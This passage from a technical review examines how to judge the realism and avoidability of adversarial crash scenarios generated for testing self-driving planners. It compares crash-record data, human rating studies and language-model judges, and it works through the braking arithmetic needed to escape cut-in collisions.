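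Another competing method had a distance of only 0.48, barely above the seeds. However, only 8% of its attempts across both collections passed the separate validity checks, and the distance covers only those. Each method's distance is based on between 13 and 142 valid scenes per collection. Thirteen five-second clips at two values per second give only 130 values, so chance alone will produce a larger distance than it does between two halves of the recordings. A fair noise level would come from random batches of recorded driving that are as small as the generated batch.

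### Should an attack look like ordinary driving?

Zeng and colleagues note that an attack is not typical driving, and expect every method's adversary to differ more from the recordings than its seed does. This weakens the case for using ordinary driving as the standard. A generator that never produced any danger could have a distance of zero from ordinary driving, while one that replayed real crashes exactly would have a higher distance. Nobody knows what distance a realistic attack should have, so a lower value is not always better.

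The comparison still catches some faults. Cars that jitter, or that constantly alternate between full throttle and full braking, will have a very large distance, and we can reject them without a theory of crashes. Ordinary recordings are also plentiful and fairly accurate. The distance is useful for flagging values far above the noise level, but it is a poor way to rank two generators with similar values.

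*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows both the use and the limits of such distances. The RCG method uses crash videos to help choose the adversary's path. Stoler and colleagues added it to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, and compared the adversaries' acceleration and yaw with those of the same cars in the unaltered Waymo scenes. The success rate in the table is the share of scenes that the tested planners completed, so a lower rate means harder scenes.

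| Scenes | Planners' success rate | Acceleration distance | Yaw distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, ordinary | 55.5% | 0.032 | 0.134 |
| Unaltered, hard | 37.1% | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| GOOSE | 42.1% | 0.617 | 0.138 |
| CAT | 32.1% | 0.291 | 0.136 |
| CAT with RCG | 39.2% | 0.281 | 0.135 |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| SEAL with RCG | 39.1% | 0.117 | 0.135 |

Yaw is not a useful measure of realism here, because every generator scores between 0.135 and 0.138 and unaltered traffic scores 0.134. But acceleration separates the generators. GOOSE, which trains its adversary by reinforcement learning, has by far the largest acceleration distance, even though its scenes are the easiest of the five generated sets.

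RCG lowers SEAL's acceleration distance by about a quarter. It also makes SEAL's scenes easier, which may account for part of the improvement, since gentler attacks usually look more like ordinary driving. CAT's scenes become easier by a similar amount, but its distance hardly changes. When both generators use RCG, their scenes are equally hard, yet CAT's distance is more than twice SEAL's, so the choice of generator affects this measure more than RCG does. The gap may be due to SEAL's adversary adjusting its driving as the scene unfolds, whereas CAT's follows a fixed path.

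The hard unaltered scenes are harder for these planners than SEAL's scenes with RCG, although the unaltered scenes' acceleration distance is less than half as large. A scene can therefore be difficult without unusual accelerations. These planners also fail by driving off the road, so the success rate does not measure only the danger from the adversary.

Stoler and colleagues call their distances a rough proxy that misses important aspects of how vehicles interact, and they compared matched scenes to illustrate these aspects. In one scene, SEAL's adversary merges straight into the ego vehicle, whereas with RCG it cuts in and narrowly misses. In another, SEAL's adversary drives across the lane towards the edge of the road and the ego vehicle hits its side, whereas with RCG both cars turn into the same lane and scrape each other. Across the matched scenes, RCG produced more near misses and glancing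 impacts, and fewer collisions at right angles.

A distribution of accelerations cannot represent such differences because it leaves out the order of events and the positions of other cars. One improvement would be to compare the adversary's motion before the attack begins with ordinary driving, and its motion afterwards with recorded crashes and near misses.

### Synthetic collisions beside California's reports

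*Synthetic versus real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) defines realism as similarity to real critical events and tests it on collisions. Its synthetic set is DeepScenario, which was made by using search algorithms to look for dangerous scenes for the Apollo driving system on a simulated map of San Francisco. Of its 33,530 scenes, 1,050 are collisions. Song and colleagues dropped one of these collisions because they could find no clear collision in the scene.

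For comparison, they used reports that companies testing self-driving cars must send to California's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days of a collision. Of the 603 reports filed by June 2023, they kept 282, excluding 67 older ones that were hard to read and 254 in which a person was driving. They could extract only five attributes from both sets: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

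| | California reports (282) | DeepScenario (1,049) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Dry road | 94.0% | 50.8% |
| No unusual road conditions | 96.8% | 100% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

Song and colleagues conclude that the distributions differ significantly. For the first four attributes, the difference was almost inevitable because DeepScenario's developers ran half of their simulations in rain and half at night, made the road wet whenever it rained, and included no roadworks or potholes. Only the type of collision depends on how the simulated vehicles moved.

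The study's two chi-square tests compare the California reports with conditions in San Francisco, not with DeepScenario, to see whether rain or darkness goes with more collisions. Rain appears in 5.0% of the reports, although it fell on 18.6% of days ($p \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$). The lighting in the reports also differs from the city's hours of daylight, twilight and night ($p = 0.00014$). Neither result shows that rain or darkness is safe, because the companies may have tested mostly on dry days. A day with one shower also counts as rainy, even if the roads were dry for most of it.

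The conclusion about collision types does not depend on those tests. The gap of 22 percentage points in rear-end collisions is more than six standard errors if we treat the collisions as independent. That assumption probably understates the standard error, because DeepScenario's searches used only four roads and may have found the same crash many times. About 29% of the synthetic collisions would have to change type to match California's mix, which is a total variation distance of 0.29.

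Song and colleagues also measured distances between individual scenes and got the opposite result. They encoded each scene's five attributes as a string of 32 zeros and ones. Removing duplicates left only 40 scenes from California and 24 from DeepScenario, and 17 of the 24 exactly matched a California scene. They then compressed each string to six numbers. On average, a DeepScenario scene was 0.17 from its nearest California neighbour, while a California scene was 0.68 from its nearest neighbour in its own set. A clustering algorithm also failed to separate the two sets.

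These small distances are weak evidence of realism because the descriptions are so coarse. DeepScenario has two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six types of collision, which allow 24 combinations. All 24 occur, so the 1,049 collisions reduce to a list of every possible label. Two rear-end collisions in clear daylight on a dry road count as identical, whether the cars met at 5 km/h or 80 km/h. The label also doesn't record which car hit the other, so a simulated ego vehicle that runs into a braking car can match a report of a human driver running into a stopped self-driving car.

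Removing duplicates also discards how common each scene is. The distances can show that a kind of scene has happened at least once, and the distributions show whether it appears in the right proportion, so the two results can differ without contradicting each other.

Other differences between the sets make any conclusion tentative. The reports come from several companies' systems on many roads, so a gap between the sets may come from the driving software rather than the quality of the scenes. The reports also describe what each vehicle was doing before the collision, using 18 options such as stopping or changing lanes. Song and colleagues could not recover this information from DeepScenario, whose files store six snapshots half a second apart. In 122 collisions, none of the snapshots shows the vehicles touching.

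### Building recorded crashes into a generator

To get information about motion, Stoler and colleagues started with roughly 1,000 surveillance videos of traffic accidents. They used existing vision software to detect the road users, track them and estimate their distance from the camera. After removing poor tracking, unavoidable collisions and clips that started too late, they had 144 crashes with 385 trajectories.

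Stoler and colleagues then labelled each manoeuvre as making the situation safer or more dangerous. Of the 117 unsafe labels, 83 (71%) were for road users who did not brake, swerve or otherwise react. In one clip, a cyclist keeps going while an approaching car brakes. Another 234 labels were for manoeuvres that reduced the danger, mostly braking (142) and swerving (86). Adversarial generators instead tend to produce drivers who steer or accelerate into the ego vehicle. The sample is not representative, because the researchers chose crashes with subtle or reactive behaviour, but it suggests that a believable adversary should often be inattentive rather than aggressive.

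RCG uses these trajectories to shape an embedding, a list of 16 numbers that summarises how a road user behaved among the surrounding traffic. Training begins with ordinary Waymo recordings. For each vehicle, software scores the risk of what the driver did and the risk if the driver had continued in the lane at constant speed. The difference between the two scores determines whether the behaviour is labelled safe, neutral or unsafe. Training then moves embeddings with the same label closer together and those with different labels further apart. A second round of training, on the crash trajectories, adjusts only a small part added to the network, because retraining the whole network made it memorise the few examples.

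RCG builds an attack by using a traffic model to propose 32 paths for the adversary. It keeps the six that come closest to where the ego vehicle drove in earlier runs, then picks the one whose embedding is nearest to those of known unsafe behaviours. These examples appear to come from the ordinary recordings, so the crash videos influence the choice mainly by changing which behaviours have similar embeddings.

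The crash videos' influence looks modest. A simple classifier that used only the embedding guessed the safety label correctly in 46.8% of cases with the videos and 46.5% without them. Random guessing among three equally common labels would be right in 33%. The videos did make the clusters within each label tighter. Stoler and colleagues report further gains when they train planners on the scenes, but the scenes could be useful for training without resembling real crashes.

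CrashSim copies the motion of a real crash more directly. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from reconstructed crashes and near misses from SHRP2, a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, and a breakdown of crashes by type from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

For each nuScenes scene, a vision-language model uses an overhead view and the crash statistics to propose an adversary and a dangerous behaviour. CrashSim then searches its library of real events for the right type of conflict, then for a similar event, and finally for an eight-second window whose opening resembles the current motion. Starting from the adversary's current position, it applies the distance covered and the change of heading in each half-second of that window to produce a rough path. During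 the last few denoising steps, this path guides a diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic. If no recorded event is similar enough, the diffusion model gets no path.

Peng and colleagues divide a crash sequence into intention formation, risk awareness, emergency response and collision. The emergency response starts when the other driver brakes hard enough. This stage made up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's scenes, and 12% when they switched off CrashSim's search of a library of real crash data. The search therefore closed half of the gap with real crashes. STRIVE and LD-scene produced little emergency response. Their adversaries mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, whereas real drivers braked increasingly hard as the collision approached.

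This tests behaviour better than a pooled acceleration distance does because it keeps the order of events. But CrashSim's guidance rewards matching the timing of the same stages, so closer agreement was to be expected. The definition also counts only braking, although more than a third of the manoeuvres that reduced the danger in Stoler and colleagues' videos were swerves.

CrashSim also comes close to the real mix of crash types. Across five broad categories, its total variation distance from the real mix was 0.093, so about 9% of its crashes would have to change category to match the real proportions. Without the model that examines the scene, the distance was 0.281. Across sixteen detailed types, adding that model reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.185 to 0.078. Lane-change crashes remain too common, because nuScenes contains many cars in adjacent lanes and CrashSim cannot create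 road layouts that the seed scenes lack.

Peng and colleagues seem to judge CrashSim's results against the same crash statistics that guide the choice of adversary, and against the same reconstructed crashes that CrashSim draws on. Agreement with these data shows that CrashSim can transfer known patterns to new scenes. Testing whether it has captured how crashes develop in general would require keeping some crashes out of the library and comparing the generated scenes with those.

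Another weakness is that the adversary does not react to the planner being tested. CrashSim generates each scene with the ego vehicle following its recorded path, and Peng and colleagues then test several planners on the fixed scenes. If a planner brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the adversary may still carry out an emergency response to a danger that no longer exists. Peng and colleagues list more reactive traffic as future work.

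Covering all the crash types is separate from matching their proportions. NHTSA lists 37 types of pre-crash situation. Zeng and colleagues count 23 that involve another road user and suit this kind of generator, and these make up 71.3% of crashes. Most of the others involve a single vehicle, an object or an animal, so an adversarial driver cannot reproduce them. Zeng and colleagues' method produced at least one valid scene for 11 types, which account for 46.9% of all crashes.

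### Gaps in the crash records

Real crashes are a more suitable standard than ordinary driving for the last seconds before impact, but the data are much worse. Peng and colleagues note that only a small fraction of crash records include trajectories complete enough to train a generator. Most records are forms, categories or videos. Paths estimated from a single camera are approximate, so a Wasserstein distance between them and generated crashes would partly measure tracking errors.

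Crash records also omit unreported crashes, and minor collisions are the most likely to be missing. Suppose a city has 100 serious junction crashes and 100 light rear-end bumps, and the police hear about 90 of the junction crashes and 40 of the bumps. Rear-end bumps then make up half of all crashes but only 31% of the records, so a generator that matched the records perfectly would produce too few of them. California's reporting rule for companies that test self-driving cars should capture more minor collisions, so the proportions in that data are not directly comparable with those in police data.

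Small samples limit what anyone can conclude about rare collision types. Only one of the 282 collisions in the California set involved a pedestrian, so the true share could be as high as 2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That is still far below DeepScenario's 10.1%, but 282 collisions are too few to distinguish a type that makes up 0.1% of collisions from one that makes up 1%.

Most crash records describe human drivers on both sides. They are useful for modeling the adversary, which usually represents a human, because they show how people behave when they look away or brake too late. They are less useful for predicting the mix of crashes that a self-driving car will have. A planner that never gets distracted should avoid many of the rear-end crashes that people cause, but it may fail in situations that people handle easily. If engineers make the mix of generated crashes match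 the mix in human driving, they may spend most of their tests on mistakes that the planner does not make.

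## Ratings by people and by language models

Few crash records contain complete trajectories, but most adults have watched a lot of traffic, so many researchers show people generated scenes and ask how realistic the scenes look. Others ask a language model, which is cheaper and can judge thousands of scenes.

### What the question measures

Ratings depend on what raters are asked. In the cut-in that leaves a gap of 4 m, a rater may find the car's path realistic because it changes lanes smoothly, but doubt that a sensible driver would pull in so close. The same rater would probably call the scene very dangerous.

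Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, asked, "How realistic are the surrounding vehicles' trajectories in this video?" Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, asked how realistic the interaction was, which also covers how a driver and a pedestrian respond to each other. Raters of *Text2Scenario* (2025), a system that turns written descriptions into scenarios, scored "driving rationality", which is a different standard because real drivers can behave irrationally, for example when drunk.

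In *TrafficAlign* (2026), six graduate students rated how likely each of 100 generated scenarios was to occur in its intended location. The average ratings were 4.55 out of 5 for New York City and 4.63 for Yellowstone. Students can judge whether a scene suits a place, but they are unlikely to know how often it happens there.

Ratings of danger depend partly on the rater's situation. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) found that participants felt significantly safer when they could control a simulated self-driving car's speed with a keyboard, while the software steered, than when they could only watch (p = 0.013). A danger score therefore can't replace a realism score or a measurement such as time to collision.

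### Thirty drivers and twelve videos

Liang and colleagues tested PtoP, a system that chooses where 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians start. It uses Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves a set of candidate starting positions towards danger while pushing them apart, so that they do not all lead to the same failure. A separate method then steers the road users during the simulation.

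Liang and colleagues picked 12 videos at random and recruited 30 experienced drivers through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. The drivers rated each video from "very unrealistic" (1) to "very realistic" (5), and explained any rating below neutral (3). Every video had a median rating of at least 3, and only one had a mean below 3.

One driver did not believe that two other cars would change lanes at the same time and crash in the real world. Another complained that cars kept changing lanes. That complaint probably reflects a fault in the generator, but the first driver may have rejected a realistic crash, because two drivers do sometimes move into the same gap.

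To measure agreement, Liang and colleagues used a weighted version of Fleiss' kappa, which can be written as

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same video, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the videos. The weights make a gap between ratings of 1 and 5 count for more than a gap between 4 and 5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance.

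Kappa was 0.714, so disagreement about the same video was only 29% of what chance would produce. A kappa this high also means that the videos differed clearly in realism. If they had all looked equally realistic, two ratings of one video would differ about as much as ratings of two different videos, and kappa would be near zero. PtoP's scenes therefore probably range from doubtful to convincing, which an average rating would not show.

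The study included no clips of real traffic rendered with the same graphics. Without them, we can't tell whether a median of 3 is a poor score or the best a simulated video can realistically get.

### Real paths in the same simulator

Pu and colleagues trained simulated drivers and pedestrians to avoid each other in close encounters, first on recordings and then in the CARLA simulator. For each of four encounters, they made one video from real recorded paths, one from generated paths and one from CARLA's default behaviour. All 12 videos showed the scene from above with the same graphics, and each participant saw them unlabelled and in a random order.

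The 51 participants had backgrounds in transport engineering or a related field. Pu and colleagues excluded seven after looking at their response patterns, six of whom had given high ratings with little variation. These six may have been careless, or they may have found all the clips believable, in which case removing them exaggerates the differences between clips. An exclusion rule fixed in advance would have avoided this doubt.

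Pu and colleagues conclude that people could not distinguish the generated behaviour from the real behaviour. They report good agreement, with an intraclass correlation of 0.763. This looks similar to the kappa of 0.714 for PtoP, but it describes the reliability of the average of 44 raters, not of a single one. The single-rater value follows from

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k} = \frac{0.763}{44 - 43 \times 0.763} \approx 0.07$$

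where $k$ is the number of raters and $r_k$ the reliability of their average. Only about 7% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the videos. The videos included CARLA's default behaviour, which served as a baseline, so these raters may have had trouble telling good behaviour from bad. If so, similar scores for real and generated clips are weak evidence that the generator is realistic.

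The participants also rated each clip on a scale and did not have to say which clips were real. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) reports a more direct test, in which 21 people sorted videos of merging traffic into real and synthetic. They were right 55.7% of the time. They mistook synthetic videos for real ones 49 times and real videos for synthetic ones 45 times.

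These counts imply about 210 judgements, so the standard error is roughly 3.4 percentage points. The result is consistent with guessing, but also with people being right 60% of the time. The test covered ordinary merging, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge an attack.

### One generator, two verdicts

ScenGE uses a language model to devise a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle, and then alters the paths of nearby cars to make the threat worse. Its developers ran a rating study, reported in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 videos in random order, with five variations of each of eight basic scenarios. Their ratings averaged 4.765 for plausibility and 4.934 for risk on five-point scales.

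For averages this high, at least 76% of the plausibility ratings and 93% of the risk ratings must have been fives. The study included no real clips and no deliberately bad ones, so the drivers might have given almost any video a high score.

ScenGE did worse in a comparison in *SAFEGEN* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). Their system, SafeGen, starts from real camera footage. A vision-language model picks where a collision could happen, an image generator adds a pedestrian to that frame, and a video model fills in the preceding frames.

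Thirty licensed drivers sat in a simulator with a 210-degree display. Each experienced a continuous sequence of 10 adversarial scenes among 40 ordinary ones, without knowing when the adversarial ones would come. After each session, they rated realism and threat on five-point scales. Ratings for SafeGen tended to be higher than those for ScenGE on both scales. Drivers often found that ScenGE's pedestrians were stiff and its scenes unfolded unnaturally.

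Including ordinary scenes is a good feature of this design, because a driver who expects a crash in every clip will brace for it. But the scenes being compared differed in more than behaviour. SafeGen's come from real footage and ScenGE's from a simulator, so drivers may have preferred SafeGen's for their picture quality. Liu and colleagues also had to adapt the competing generators to produce conflicts with pedestrians, because those generators mostly produce conflicts between vehicles. ScenGE scored almost perfectly in one study and did less well in the other, which suggests that ratings depend heavily on what else the raters see.

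SafeGen's scenes also had a time to collision below 0.5 seconds and required braking at 15–20 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. People can evidently find a scene realistic even when a car with ordinary tyres could not brake in time.

### Graphics and false expectations

A video shows much more than motion, and raters react to all of it. Birchler and colleagues studied this directly by showing 50 participants a self-driving car in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG.tech. BeamNG.tech also simulates how vehicles deform in a crash. Participants watched on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, both from outside the car and from the driver's seat. The tests used computer-generated roads, with and without obstacles.

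The participants rated safety after each test, and realism once for each simulator. They also gave reasons, which Birchler and colleagues sorted into categories:

| Reason for the realism rating | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects, scenery and weather | 32 | 14 |
| Physical motion and crashes | 16 | 11 |
| Placement, size and number of objects | 11 | 14 |
| Feeling of being there | 16 | 2 |
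| Shape and surface of the road | 9 | 5 |
| Traffic rules and common sense | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 0 | 1 |

Of the 141 reasons, 64 were about appearance or the feeling of being there, and only 37 were about motion or traffic rules. A general question about realism therefore measures the graphics at least as much as the driving. Participants' age also affected their realism ratings, so students may give different ratings from older drivers.

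Asking a narrower question, such as Liang and colleagues' question about trajectories, should reduce the problem. Showing every clip with the same graphics removes the problem from comparisons between clips. Expensive equipment such as a headset may matter less, at least for ratings of danger. Participants in Birchler and colleagues' study rated the tests as slightly less safe when they used a headset, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). They rated failing tests, in which the car left its lane, as less safe than passing ones, so their ratings were not just noise.

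Real behaviour can also look unrealistic. Webster and Amos (2019), in *A Turing Test for Crowds*, showed 384 students six pairs of videos. Each pair had one real crowd and one simulated crowd, both drawn as moving circles seen from above, and the students had to pick the real one. They averaged 1.6 correct answers out of 6, below the 3 expected from guessing.

Over a third of the students (36%) got every pair wrong, compared with about 1.6% expected by chance. They consistently saw a difference between the two kinds of crowd but mistook the simulated one for the real one. Many attributed rapid or seemingly random changes of direction to the simulation, although these occurred in the real crowd. Tuning a generator to satisfy such raters would make it less realistic.

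Drivers have far more experience of traffic than students have of crowds seen from above, so they should be better at judging ordinary driving. But most drivers have seen few crashes, so they may be no better than the students at judging the last second before one. A driver who looks at a phone and never brakes may seem unrealistic on video, even though Stoler and colleagues found that most of the unsafe behaviour in their crash videos was a failure to react.

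Strict and generous raters also use a five-point scale differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023) avoids this by showing people several continuations of the same opening scene and asking them to pick the most realistic. Raters can also answer that none is realistic, so that an unrealistic scene isn't chosen just because the others are worse.

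### Language models as judges

By May 2025, there was little research on using language models to judge driving scenes. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists only two representative studies of realism assessment. One is *Reality Bites* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which started with 64 scenes from DeepScenario, the synthetic set that Song and colleagues compared with California's crash reports.

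Wu and colleagues turned each scene into text, with one sentence about the road, one about the weather, and a list of the position, rotation, velocity and angular velocity of the ego vehicle and one other vehicle at half-second intervals. They also made 512 variations by raising or lowering one of the other vehicle's four properties by 1%, and replayed them all to check that they were still realistic. They then asked three language models to judge each scene ten times.

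In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models. The last column of the table gives a robustness score, which runs from −5 to 20.

| Model | Share of answers "realistic" | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 12.59 |
| Llama2-13B | 65.7% | 9.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 5.60 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 10.74 |
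| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.7% | 12.37 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 12.90 |

Because every scene was supposed to be realistic, both studies treat the first column as a success rate, and the test can detect only one kind of error, the rejection of a realistic scene. Suppose judge A accepts 80% of realistic scenes and 10% of unrealistic ones, while judge B accepts 80% of both. Both score 80% on this test, but B is useless as a filter. If half of a generator's scenes are unrealistic, 89% of the scenes that A accepts will be realistic, compared with 50% of those that B accepts.

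The robustness score has the same weakness. If a model answers "realistic" $a$ times out of ten for an original scene and $b$ times for its variation, the score is

$$RS = \frac{a+b}{2} + \min(a,b) - |a-b|$$

A program that always answers "realistic" scores $10 + 10 - 0 = 20$, the maximum. One that chose each answer by coin flip would score about 7.4 on average, more than Mistral-7B did.

GPT-5 accepted fewer scenes than the much older GPT-3.5. It may be less accurate at this task, or the additional scenes it rejected may have real faults. The labels are too uncertain to show which. DeepScenario's generator keeps a safe distance around each new object and uses recorded weather, but neither rule ensures that a vehicle drives realistically afterwards.

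The variations are also larger than "1%" suggests, because positions are measured from the map's origin. In one example, the other vehicle starts at (−273.203, 10.208, −6.955). If the units are metres, scaling these coordinates up by 1% moves the vehicle about 2.7 m along the ground and lifts it 10 cm. That could put it across a lane line, depending on the direction of the road. The models also had no lane coordinates, so they could not determine where the vehicle was on the road.

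The 2025 study suggests using the robustness score as a goal for generating scenes. That would be risky when it is unknown how well the judge rejects bad scenes, because the search would probably find scenes that the judge wrongly accepts, just as a search inside a learned traffic prior finds the prior's errors.

Comparing several models' ratings is a partial check on their reliability. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), a system that edits driving videos according to written instructions, uses GPT-4o to estimate how often vehicles collide or leave the road. Its developers repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models ranked three video systems in the same order on both measures. But their estimates of LangDriveCTRL's off-road rate varied more than sevenfold, from 0.45% (Claude) to 1.73% (GPT-4o) and 3.36% (Gemini).

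The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the rates. The rankings could still be wrong if the models make the same mistakes, and agreement among models doesn't show that people would agree with them. Where the positions of the vehicles and the road edges are known, an engineer can calculate both rates directly and check the judge's rates against them.

A better test includes scenes that the judge ought to reject. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a test for general video, called ImplausiBench. It has 150 real videos, each paired with a generated one that starts from the same frame but contains a clear physical violation, such as an object that vanishes or passes through something solid. The two videos in a pair share a multiple-choice question, and the right answer depends on which video the model is given.

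Motamed and colleagues also gave language models the questions without the videos, and rewrote the answer choices until the models could no longer pick the correct ones from the wording alone. Human graders and a language model scored the answers. Existing video-language models had difficulty identifying the violations.

The videos cover subjects from cooking to vehicles, so the results don't show how well a model would judge driving. A judge of adversarial scenes also has to notice subtler problems than vanishing objects, such as a driver who brakes for no reason. The tested models had difficulty with obvious violations, which suggests they would struggle with subtler ones too, though newer models may do better. The driving studies above include no comparable set of unrealistic scenes and no check of the models' answers against human ratings.

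### A blinded test with real near-crashes

Small samples are a common objection to rating studies, and the number of clips usually matters more than the number of raters. Suppose clips of the same kind differ in how realistic they look, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and individual ratings of one clip scatter around its average with a standard deviation of 1 point. If $m$ real and $m$ generated clips each get ratings from the same $k$ people, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about

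$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(0.6^2 + \frac{1^2}{k}\right)}$$

With four clips of each kind and 30 raters, this is 0.44 points. Using 300 raters lowers it only to 0.43, but using 50 clips of each kind lowers it to 0.13. Pairing each generated clip with a real one that begins similarly, as Pu and colleagues did, should reduce it further.

Researchers can also bias a result by choosing their best clips. Liang and colleagues avoided this by drawing videos at random, and Text2Scenario also sampled at random, taking 23 of 368 scenarios. A stricter test would sample from everything the generator produces, including its failures, rather than only from scenes that passed a filter.

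A convincing study would take these precautions and also include real near-crashes, such as those in the reconstructed SHRP2 events that CrashSim draws on. The researchers would show real and generated scenes with the same graphics and match them by type of conflict and by how close the vehicles came to colliding. Every clip would stop just before the vehicles were closest, so that an impact could not reveal which clips were generated.

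They would also have to equalise the noise in the two sets of paths. Reconstructed vehicles may jitter because of tracking errors, and raters could use this to tell the sets apart. Webster and Amos dealt with a similar problem by adding small errors to the simulated crowd to match those in the real one.

Most clips would show ordinary recorded traffic, as in SafeGen's simulator study. A few would contain deliberate faults, such as a one-second lane change or a car that slides sideways. Anyone who rated the faulty clips as highly as ordinary traffic would be excluded under a rule written before the study began. Separate groups of raters would answer the questions about the path, the driver's behaviour and the danger, so that a person's judgement of danger would not influence their realism score.

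The researchers would also decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as equivalence, say 0.3 points. Failing to find a significant difference would not show equivalence, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Pu and colleagues make the same point about times to collision and test those for equivalence.

A language model could judge the same clips. The researchers could measure how often it accepts the faulty ones and compare its agreement with human raters to the agreement between two groups of people.

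The generated scenes should then score about as high as the real near-crashes, which may score well below 5. If real near-crashes averaged 3.4 and a generator's scenes averaged 4.8, the generator would probably match people's expectations better than it matches real driving.

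## Avoidability: whether the ego vehicle could have escaped

People can find a crash realistic even when no car could have braked in time, so engineers have to check separately whether it was avoidable. A crash is avoidable if the ego vehicle could still have escaped it once the threat was observable.

Avoidability is different from plausibility. A driver waiting at a red light can be hit from behind by someone looking at a phone. Such crashes happen, and the waiting driver can do nothing about them. An implausible attack, on the other hand, may be easy to escape. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that tries to leave the ego vehicle a way out. In one of its scenes, a car fails to block the ego vehicle and then reverses towards it to try again. Few real drivers would do that, however much time the ego vehicle has to react.

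### The braking a cut-in requires

Suppose the gap is $d$ when the threat becomes observable, the ego vehicle is closing at speed $v$, and it starts to brake after a delay $\delta$. If the other car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by $v\delta$ before the braking starts, and the ego vehicle then needs a deceleration of at least

$$a_{\mathrm{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2\,(d - v\delta)}$$

In the cut-in example, the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s and the other car at 10 m/s, so $v$ is 5 m/s. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, light braking is enough for the 10 m gap, but the 4 m gap needs more than 8 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. Other delays give different results:

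| Delay before braking | Braking needed, 10 m gap | Braking needed, 4 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 m/s² | 3.1 m/s² |
| 0.6 s | 1.8 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 2.5 m/s² | Collision before braking starts |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | Collision before braking starts |

Avoidability also depends on the road surface. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can avoid the car with the 10 m gap on dry asphalt, but not on a wet road where the tyres can deliver only 4.9 m/s².

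The formula also assumes that the other car doesn't brake. If it cuts in with a 10 m gap and immediately brakes to a standstill at 4.5 m/s², the ego vehicle has to brake at 9.3 m/s² instead of 1.8 m/s².

When the threat counts as observable can matter even more. Zeng and colleagues count a cut-in as starting once the car has shifted more than 0.5 m sideways for at least 0.4 seconds. Suppose the car takes three seconds to change lanes, and the gap is 4 m when it first overlaps the ego vehicle's path. The car passed the 0.5 m mark about 0.55 seconds earlier, so the ego vehicle's delay before braking is almost over when the paths overlap, and it needs to decelerate at only 3.3 m/s². If the delay is counted from the overlap, it needs 12.5 m/s².

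Foresight also makes crashes appear more avoidable. In the 4 m case, an ego vehicle that had information about the attack one second before the onset would have 9 m available and could avoid the crash by braking at 1.4 m/s². A test that allows such foresight will therefore classify many unavoidable crashes as avoidable.

A cautious driver can get a similar benefit without foresight. If the ego vehicle had slowed to 12 m/s because the next lane was moving slowly, it would have needed to brake at only 0.7 m/s² in the 4 m case, even with the 0.6-second delay. A crash that is unavoidable after the onset can therefore still result from a poor decision before it.

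Unavoidable crashes also differ in severity. With a 4 m gap, braking at 8 m/s² reduces the closing speed at impact from 5 m/s to 3 m/s, which removes 64% of the impact energy. A planner that doesn't brake at all is faulty, even though no planner could have prevented the crash. Engineers who delete every unavoidable scene will miss this fault.

### STRIVE's search for an escape

For each collision it generates, STRIVE, by Rempe and colleagues, searches for a path that the ego vehicle could have taken to avoid it. Starting from the finished attack, it adjusts the ego vehicle's latent vector for 200 steps to find a path that hits nothing, stays on the road and remains reasonably likely under the traffic model. It also readjusts the other vehicles' vectors throughout to keep those vehicles on their attacking paths, because the decoder would otherwise change those paths in response to the new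 ego path. The attack covers six seconds, but STRIVE checks the escape path for eight, so that the clip doesn't end with the ego vehicle about to crash.

The search found an escape in 82.4% of the collisions with the replayed ego vehicle and 86.8% of those with the rule-based planner. In the 139 scenes where both STRIVE and the Bicycle baseline caused a collision, it found an escape from 83.5% of STRIVE's attacks and 73.4% of Bicycle's. When Rempe and colleagues changed the objective so that every vehicle tried to hit the ego vehicle at once, the share of collisions with an escape fell to 58.1%.

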